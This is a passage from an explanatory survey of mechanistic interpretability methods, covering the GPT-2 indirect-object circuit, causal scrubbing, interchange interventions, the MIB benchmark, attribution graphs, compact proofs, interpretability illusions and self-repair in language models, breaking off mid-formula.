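The best-known example concerns GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They measured the model's success by how much higher it scored the right name than the other, before the scores are converted to probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

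GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. To find the heads that mattered, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's activation with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let this change reach the output directly but not through other heads. If the score fell sharply, the head was contributing to the answer. They then used the same method to find the heads that influenced the ones they had found.

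The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to keep "John" from being copied, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Another group lowers the score of the correct name, which the researchers guess may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for such a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without a set of parts K. Let F(X) be the average score after ablating everything outside X.

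- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of parts of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there should be a set K of other parts for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A circuit is faithful, then, if it does about as well as the model. It is complete if the two also remain similar after losing the same parts, and minimal if every part makes a difference in some situation. Suppose a model and a proposed circuit get these scores:

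| | Whole model | Circuit alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else removed | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Same parts removed from both | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The circuit looks faithful because it recovers 90% of the model's score. But removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model almost destroys the circuit's performance, while the model keeps 70% of its own. The model must contain other parts that can do the task, which the circuit omits.

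This can happen when a model has two identical routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own. A circuit with only one route is perfectly faithful, but someone who used it to predict the effect of cutting that route would wrongly expect the behaviour to disappear. The example also shows why minimality needs the set K. In a circuit with both routes, removing part of one has no effect until the other is gone.

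GPT-2's circuit recovered 87% of the model's score, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Completeness was harder to test because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The researchers tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps between the circuit and the full model. They then searched for a damaging subset by adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score. The circuit was therefore incomplete by their own criterion. Part of the reason may be backup heads, which take over when others are ablated.

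Faithfulness alone would have been a poor guide to which circuit was better. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's score, came within 0.1 of the full model's score but failed the completeness test even on random subsets of heads. Every head in the full circuit passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the original.

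The three criteria also apply only to the parts researchers have examined. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads and left the model's other main component, the multilayer perceptrons (blocks of units that process each position separately), running as usual. Ablating nearly all of these blocks together made the model unable to do the task, so they are part of the mechanism. The circuit does not explain what they do.

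The circuit did allow a prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it err more often. The researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" between a sentence about John and Mary going to the store and one in which John gave something away. The model then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not alone cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the circuit does with them.

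### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

The three criteria show whether a set of parts is enough to produce a behaviour, but not whether the description of what each part does is correct. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a procedure for testing both.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a network checks whether either of the first two numbers in its input is above 3. On this account, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number are irrelevant. If so, the researcher should be able to replace part A's activation for the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation for (8, 0, 4) without changing the output, since 5 and 8 are both above 3. Part C's activation should be replaceable with its activation for any other input.

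Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once. Working back from the output, the program replaces each part's activation with its activation on an input chosen at random from those the account treats as equivalent. If the account is right, the network should perform as well as before. But if part A actually checks whether the number is above 6, replacing a 5 with an 8 will introduce errors. A test that only removed part C would miss this mistake.

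Redwood Research measures the result as

share recovered = (L₀ − L_scrubbed) ÷ (L₀ − L_normal),

where L is the model's average error and L₀ is the error when someone shuffles the correct answers at random. The researchers tested an explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets such as "(()())" are balanced. They had identified three heads that checked different conditions. Adding an account of how two of these heads got their information gave a score of 88%, and adding one for the third head instead gave 84%. With both additions the score was 72%. More detailed explanations allow more swaps, so they have more opportunities to fail.

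They also studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The usual simple account recovered only 35% of a small model's performance. This rose to 86% when the researchers allowed information to flow along additional routes, including routes for comparing three consecutive pieces of text rather than one.

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If every sentence that mentions a doctor also mentions a hospital, the test will accept the claim that a part responds to doctors even if it actually responds to hospitals. An explanation's score can also be too high when it omits parts that hinder the behaviour. In GPT-2, leaving out the heads that lower the correct name's score could make the remaining heads seem to explain more than they do. Redwood Research suggests exposing such omissions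 by letting an adversary add whatever details would lower the explanation's score most.

It is also unclear how high a score should be. One of the method's developers wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability, partly because of these results. Another researcher replied that explanations of several small networks had done well under causal scrubbing, so the lower scores for explanations of more complicated models may have been accurate.

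### Predicting what a swap will change

An interchange intervention swaps activations, as causal scrubbing does, but the swap should change the output in a specific way instead of leaving it unchanged. Interchange interventions are based on causal abstraction, which treats a simple algorithm as a correct description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

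Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give an example with addition. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1. Adding 30 and 47 involves no carry. If someone takes the carry from the second sum and inserts it into the first, the algorithm should output 32 instead of 42. The researchers choose the activations that they think represent the carry, patch them from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25, and see whether the network also outputs 32. Over N pairs of inputs,

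interchange intervention accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[network's output = algorithm's output],

where both outputs come after the swap and the bracket counts as 1 if they agree and 0 if not.

Unlike a comparison of ordinary answers, this can distinguish carrying from a method of addition that has no carry to swap.

One variable in an algorithm may correspond to a combination of many units in a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Causal Abstraction* with a task in which a network is given two pairs of shapes and must classify whether both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then compares the two results. The researchers hand-built one network to follow this algorithm, with separate units for each comparison, and it behaved like the algorithm under every interchange intervention they defined. In a second network, which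 had learned the task from examples, the algorithm was not apparent from the weights. Distributed alignment search found it by learning a rotation of the activations that made interchange interventions succeed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits this method with making interchange interventions practical for large language models.

Researchers still have to propose the algorithm they test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong correspondence between the algorithm and the network may miss a structure that is there. Low accuracy therefore does not show that the network lacks the variable.

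### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Until 2025, researchers who proposed a new way to find circuits usually tested it on their own tasks with their own measures. Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so that others could compare methods directly. Its four tasks are choosing the right name, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The benchmark uses four ordinary language models with up to 8 billion weights and a fifth that Mueller's team trained to contain a known circuit.

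For circuits, MIB starts from a ratio,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference in score between two possible answers, C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that behaves like the network gets 1. Each method has to produce circuits of several sizes, with k as the share of the network's connections that a circuit contains. The benchmark then calculates

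circuit performance = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk, and

distance from the model = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

One measure is high when a circuit does the task well, even if it does better than the network. Another is low when a circuit matches the network, including its tendencies to get the task wrong. The second is better for explaining what the network does, because leaving out parts that hinder the task can raise a circuit's score on the first. Neither measure removes the same parts from both the network and the circuit, as Wang and colleagues' completeness test does, so a circuit could still score well without the backup heads, which take over when other heads are removed.

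The table gives some of the results for the name task. The first three columns show the distance from the model, where lower is better. The last column shows how well each method identified the known circuit's connections, measured as the probability that the method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| How researchers found the circuit | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Known circuit identified |
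|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Fast estimate, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Fast estimate, learned constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | not reported | 0.77 |
| Fast estimate, activations from another input | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Refined estimate, activations from another input | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Exact patching of one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | not reported | 0.28 |

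The estimates predict how much patching each connection would change the output, so researchers don't have to patch each one. The refined version repeats the estimate at several steps between the two activations. A closely related refinement did best on average across all the tasks.

Exact patching gave the best circuit for GPT-2, but it did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, so its results may not predict what happens when many connections are missing at once.

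MIB's other track uses interchange interventions. For the multiple-choice questions about colours, distributed alignment search found activations in Llama-3.1 that behaved like the hypothesised "answer" variable in 94% of cases on average, and in all cases in the best layer. For the carry in addition, the average was only 54% and the best layer reached 65%. In Gemma-2, these figures were 31% and 35%. The carry results fit Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without carrying, although the models are different and the search may have missed a carry. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's ordinary units.

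The researchers used only inputs that the model answered correctly, so a high score in this track does not show that the algorithm explains the model's errors. Errors are often the reason people want an explanation.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition later that year that extended the comparison. One team combined several ways of scoring connections and raised circuit performance for GPT-2 on the name task from 2.30, the best earlier method's score, to 2.43. Another team discarded connections that helped the answer in some samples and hurt it in others, which produced circuits that matched the model more closely. No method was best on both performance and closeness to the model. In the other track, adding a non-linear step to distributed alignment search raised its average accuracy for the continent of a city in Llama-3.1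 from 75% to 84%.

### The part that an attribution graph leaves unexplained

In MIB, the goal is to find one circuit that explains a model's performance on many similar inputs, while an attribution graph describes the computation for a single prompt, as in Anthropic's study of how Claude adds. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build an attribution graph by first training a replacement for the model's multilayer perceptrons. The replacement has up to 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at each position in the text, so it is easier to interpret than the original units.

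The replacement is imperfect. The researchers tested the largest version built for an 18-layer model on prompts that the original model completed correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. Its most likely next piece of text matched the original's in half the cases.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever part of the original activations the features fail to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each head copies from each position. The output then exactly matches the original model's. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is complete, because the error nodes would produce it however poor the features were.

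The graph connects the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the output. The strength of a connection from feature s to feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight between them. Adding up the connections into a feature gives its total input, so a reader can see how much came from each source. Nothing leads into an error node, and whatever a feature receives from one remains unexplained.

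Two scores measure how much this matters. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score, which is more lenient, averages the share of input to each feature and to the output that does not come directly from an error node, giving more weight to features with more influence on the output.

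Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% from the prompt and 25% from another error node. Then

replacement score = 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, and

completeness score = (1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.80) ≈ 0.78.

Error terms account for 40% of the computation by the stricter measure and 22% by the other. The second figure is lower because that measure counts an explained step even when the step before it is unexplained. Longer chains of features usually increase the difference.

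A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt, so the researchers also remove the weaker ones to make it readable. With their usual settings, this leaves a tenth of the nodes and makes the graph less complete, reducing the share of the behaviour it explains by 20%.

The researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model. In the sum 36 + 59, they reversed the features for the final 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it now worked out the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that these features affect the last digit and not the tens digit, but this was not enough to predict what the last digit would be.

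Freezing the attention patterns leaves another gap. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows how each of the last three words contributes its first letter, but not why the attention heads copied information from those words rather than others. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns.

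### Proving how well a model performs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures understanding of a model through mathematical proofs about it. A proof has to account for anything the proposed mechanism leaves unexplained, which would be easy to overlook in a diagram.

Researchers studied small models that output the largest number in a list. Running such a model on every possible list proves how accurate it is, but this is slow and requires no understanding of how the model works. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (almost 17 million) cases. Such a proof resembles the complete table for the loan model.

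A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, which requires a correct account of how the model works. If someone can show that larger numbers always receive more attention, and by how much, they can rule out errors for a large group of lists without running the model on each one. The researchers compare proofs by their length, measured by the computation needed to check them, and by the accuracy they guarantee. A short proof with a guarantee close to the model's real accuracy is strong evidence that someone has understood the mechanism. If the account is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof will either need more computation or guarantee a lower accuracy.

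Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism led to better guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reward several explanatory virtues at once, including simplicity and accuracy.

The main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is that trained networks contain many small irregularities with no obvious pattern. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the output in the wrong direction, even though they may mostly cancel out. These worst-case errors add up from one step to the next until the guarantee becomes useless, so a weak guarantee does not show that an explanation is wrong.

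### How the tests can mislead

The scores from most other tests depend on how researchers remove a part. In MIB's results for GPT-2, changing only the activations used to find the circuit reduced the circuit's distance from the model from 0.29 to 0.03. Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found with activations from another input to do better, because the final test used the same kind of replacement. The order was reversed on the model with a known circuit, where average activations did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73). A method can therefore get a better score partly because it resembles the test.

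In 2024, Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method could greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They argued that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to do. If the replacement sentence swaps the names Mary and John, the circuit has to tell the two apart. If it contains a random name instead, the circuit only has to make Mary more likely than that name, which is easier and may need fewer parts. As with contrasts in why-questions, two researchers who use different replacement sentences are explaining the output relative to different alternatives, so they can find different circuits without either being wrong.

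Small changes in the sentences can also affect how closely a circuit matches the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a circuit for the name task that was found using sentences with two people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its faithfulness was 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The circuit was therefore poor even on the kind of sentence it came from, but another circuit, found using sentences with filler text, scored 0.33 on the ordinary two-person sentences. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that many automatic methods treat a part as equally relevant at every position in the text, so they can miss mechanisms that work differently from one word to the next.

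Patching can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how with a tiny network. For an input x, its three units have activations x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit).

The output equals x, and only the third unit carries the information. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

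Now suppose a researcher patches the combined activity of the first two units from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The sum of the two units has to rise from 1 to 5, and the patch divides the increase equally between them. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output through the second unit, a route the network never uses on its own, and leaves the third unit, which normally determines the output, unchanged. The result could therefore mislead the researcher into thinking they had found where the network stores its input.

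Methods such as distributed alignment search could find combinations like this because they search for whatever makes the patch succeed. Geiger and other developers of the method replied that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the method. The tiny network still shows that a successful patch is not enough on its own, and that researchers should also check whether the patched units vary and affect the output during normal operation.

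More flexible searches make this worse. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods, including those behind the improved scores in the competition, may be able to find almost any variable, even one that the model does not contain. They cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who matched an algorithm for the name task to language models with random weights and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although those models could not do the task at all. The search itself had learned the algorithm and imposed it on the activations.

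### Two mechanisms for the same network

Even careful researchers can propose different mechanisms for the same behaviour. A clear example comes from networks trained on group multiplication. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

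Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, multiply the matrices for a and b, and give each possible answer c the score

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where ρ turns a shuffle into its matrix, c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. In a simple version, the matrix records where each card goes. The score is then the number of cards that c puts in the right place, and only the correct answer gets all five.

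Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found a different algorithm. In their account, units in the network sort shuffles into classes called cosets. One class contains all 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place. The network can identify the right answer by combining many of these classifications, without multiplying any matrices.

Both teams supported their accounts with experiments on the networks. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, the two mechanisms are inconsistent, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them. A matrix that records where each card goes also contains the information about which coset a shuffle belongs to, so evidence for one account could easily look like evidence for the other.

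Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, re-examined the networks and found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. They then turned the explanations into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. With their own account, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks trained on shuffles of five cards, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. With either of the earlier accounts alone, they could not guarantee any useful accuracy. This is good evidence that the earlier accounts were incomplete, though not that everything in them was false. The new account may be incomplete too, since it gave no such guarantee for more than half the networks.

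In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests could ever single out one mechanism. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. The researchers trained very small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first one that worked.

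Researchers have tried to explain tiny networks using both common approaches. When they started with circuits, they found several that reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit often had more than one possible interpretation. When they started with algorithms, they found several that matched the same network under interchange interventions, and one algorithm could match different sets of activations. If tiny networks have many explanations that pass these tests, a researcher who finds one for a large network has little reason to think it is the only one.

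Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps someone control it. From an interventionist point of view, two explanations that predict the same effect for every possible change can be used to answer the same what-if questions, so they are equally deep in that respect. But the mechanisms that pass today's tests have been shown to match only on the changes researchers have tried. If one mechanism predicts that a certain ablation will destroy the behaviour and another predicts that it will not, researchers can run the ablation to decide between them.

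Stricter tests can reduce the number of candidate mechanisms. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which several circuits got perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only one of them scored highest for completeness, and it also scored highest for working independently of the rest of the network.

Researchers can also test the methods on networks whose mechanism is known in advance, such as Geiger and colleagues' handmade network and the fifth model in MIB. They can then check directly whether a method finds the right connections, instead of inferring this from the output. The best method in MIB's table ranked a connection from the known circuit above one from outside it 81% of the time. That is much better than chance, but it would still leave many wrong connections in an explanation of a large model. The methods could also do worse on networks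 that learn a task without being trained towards a chosen circuit, because those networks may have more duplicate routes and small irregularities.

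## What is missing from an explanation that stops at the immediate cause?

Explanations of a model's output are more often a single sentence, such as "the model said this because feature F was active", than a tested circuit. Even if the sentence is true, it leaves out what made F active, how F changed the output, and whether the model would have given the same output without F. Researchers need a different experiment to fill each of these gaps.

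The size of each gap depends on where F is in the network. If F responds to a word in the prompt, its cause is obvious, but most of the computation still lies between F and the output. If F comes just before the output and raises the score of one word, its effect is obvious, but the explanation leaves out almost everything that led to F.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The explanation "because the prompt says Dallas" is true, but it fits at least two computations. The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

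Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the features behind this answer with an attribution graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". To test these steps, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.

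In the clearest test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still contained "Dallas".

Someone who knows only that the word "Dallas" mattered could not have predicted the result of swapping out Texas inside the network. They could predict that the model would answer "Sacramento" if the prompt said "Oakland", but only by assuming that it gets capitals right, and a model that had memorised every answer would get them right too. The swap distinguishes a model that works out the state first from one that goes straight from the city to the capital, because the second would have no representation of Texas to replace.

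"Because of Texas" is also incomplete, since Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut alongside the two-step computation that does not go through the state. They also had to activate the replacement features more strongly when these did not represent a US state, which suggests that such features fit less naturally into the computation.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, checked whether the intermediate step is common. They wrote 100 questions of this kind, half about US states and half about countries, and traced how Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, answered them. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, grouped the features by meaning and found a group for the state or country in 97 cases. The researchers themselves found the missing features in two of the other three. Suppressing the group made the correct capital less likely, and doubling its activation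 made the capital more likely, even on questions Gemma had initially got wrong. The step is therefore not unique to the Dallas question, though these tests did not measure how much of each answer came through a shortcut.

### Why "it did not know" does not explain an invented answer

When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it apologised and said it could not name one. The model did not know the answer in either case, so lack of knowledge, the obvious explanation for the error, can't explain why it named a paper for Karpathy but not for Batson.

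Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the model something, and that these features lead it to apologise and decline to answer. Features that respond to familiar people and topics suppress the "can't answer" features. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiarity features are active, the "can't answer" features are weak, and the model answers "Basketball". The model does not recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the familiarity features stay inactive and the model apologises.

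Karpathy's name activated several of the same familiarity features as Jordan's, though more weakly. These features suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't name a correct paper, and it then produced a plausible guess. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they activated these features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

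The explanation has thus gone from "the model did not know" to "a signal that the name was familiar switched off the model's default apology for not knowing". The longer explanation suggests that invented answers should be most common when a question asks for an obscure fact about a well-known person. It also suggests a fix, making the familiarity signal depend more on whether the model has the particular fact.

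Some of the experiments did not fit this account. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They chose their published examples from the successes, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

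### Why attention went where it did

An explanation can also stop too early in the middle of a network. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the output, meaning that the model produced "Sally" because its attention heads copied information from the first one. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call this "not a useful explanation" because it leaves out why the heads copied from that word.

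They filled the gap by splitting each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. One feature in each pair is active at the current position, where the head is looking for information, and the other at an earlier position that it might copy from. Roughly,

attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ × bⱼ × wᵢⱼ + remainder,

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current position, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier one, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly this head responds to the pair. The remainder covers constant terms and whatever the features fail to capture.

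To predict "Sally", the heads matched partly on any name and partly on the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already marked the first "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt". When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what the heads could match, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

Tracing attention can also show that the natural guess about the missing step is wrong. Kamath and colleagues studied a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found that some attention heads respond when the object and the colour fit together, and others when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence of the more obvious method, in which the model works out the colour of a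 banana and compares it with the colour in the question. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without first calculating the answer.

The new explanation is also incomplete. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads attended to the option that carried a "correct answer" feature. The researchers could see that this feature came from "1945" together with the words about the end of the war, but they couldn't see the rest of how it was produced because of error nodes, which stand for the unexplained part of the computation.

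### Total, direct and indirect effects

Knowing what activated F and how F affected the output is not enough to tell whether the model would have given the same output without F. Researchers usually test this by ablating F, but the result depends on whether they let the rest of the network change in response.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish three effects. Let f be a part's normal activation and f′ its activation after the intervention. Let m stand for the normal activations of all the other parts, and m′ for their activations once they have responded to the change. If Y is the score of the model's answer, then

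total effect = Y(f′, m′) − Y(f, m),

direct effect = Y(f′, m) − Y(f, m), and

indirect effect = Y(f, m′) − Y(f, m).

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect of changing one part of a model. The direct effect is the change when everything else stays as it was. The indirect effect is the change when the part itself stays normal but the other parts behave as if it had changed.

Suppose one part of a network, A, contributes 4 of a score of 5, and the rest of the network contributes 1. A backup part, B, is inactive while A is present but supplies 3 when A is missing.

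| | From A | From B | From the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| A removed, B held as it was | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A kept, B responding as if A were gone | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| B removed | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| A and B removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing A has a direct effect of 1 − 5 = −4, an indirect effect of 8 − 5 = +3, and a total effect of 4 − 5 = −1. (The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the score is a simple sum, which is not true of every network.) An ordinary ablation therefore makes A look minor, although A supplied 80% of the score. It also makes B look irrelevant, because removing B alone changes nothing, but removing both A and B lowers the score by 4 points.

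If a score of 4 is enough for the same answer to win, the model would have given that answer without A, even though A contributed most to it in the normal run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the part that acts in the intact network or the parts that compensate for its loss should count as responsible, and leave the question open. The direct effect is more informative for someone who wants to know how this answer arose. Someone who plans to stop the behaviour by removing A needs the total effect, which shows that the plan would fail.

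### How networks compensate for a missing part

McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the layers after it.

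In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention heads in layer 20. Some later multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. This compensation is called the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

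This model learned to compensate even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout had been a common guess for why networks learn to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in several families of models, using ordinary text and removing single attention heads. They measure

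self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, and the score falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the example with A and B, it is −1 − (−4) = 3.

Self-repair occurred in all the model families tested, but it was irregular. A model might compensate almost fully for the loss of a head in one sentence and hardly at all in the next, and sometimes it did better without the head. Adding a fixed percentage to ablation results therefore can't correct them for self-repair.

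Part of the compensation, perhaps 30%, did not come from any backup. Before a language model calculates its final scores, it divides the activations by a number S that reflects their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so S falls to a lower value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change in the score is

change = (S ÷ S′ − 1) × original score + (S ÷ S′) × change in direct effect.

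If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S ÷ S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scaling hides more than half of the head's contribution.

More recent research has looked for the parts that compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined GPT-2's circuit for choosing between the names Mary and John. Removing the three heads that mainly copy the right name to the output changed the model's margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each one separately and adding up the effects.

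Gong and colleagues proved that the measurements researchers usually take of a single part in an intact network can be identical for an inactive backup and a part that does nothing. Their method therefore removes each candidate twice, once from the intact network and once after the main heads are gone, and calculates

growth = size of the effect with the main heads removed − size of the effect in the intact network.

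In the example above, B's growth is 3 − 0 = 3, while an irrelevant part's is 0. The real method measures changes to the scores of all possible next words. It ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Adding the heads it found to the circuit reduced a measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. However, researchers must already know which main heads to remove. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance.

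### Backups or counterweights?

"Backup" suggests a part that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensating parts were active all along and pushing the other way. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false, and found that one or two units carried about half of the answer in each. Instead of just deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it favours neither answer, to −1, its value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later part r contributed to the right answer:

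contribution of r = own_r + γ_r × λ,

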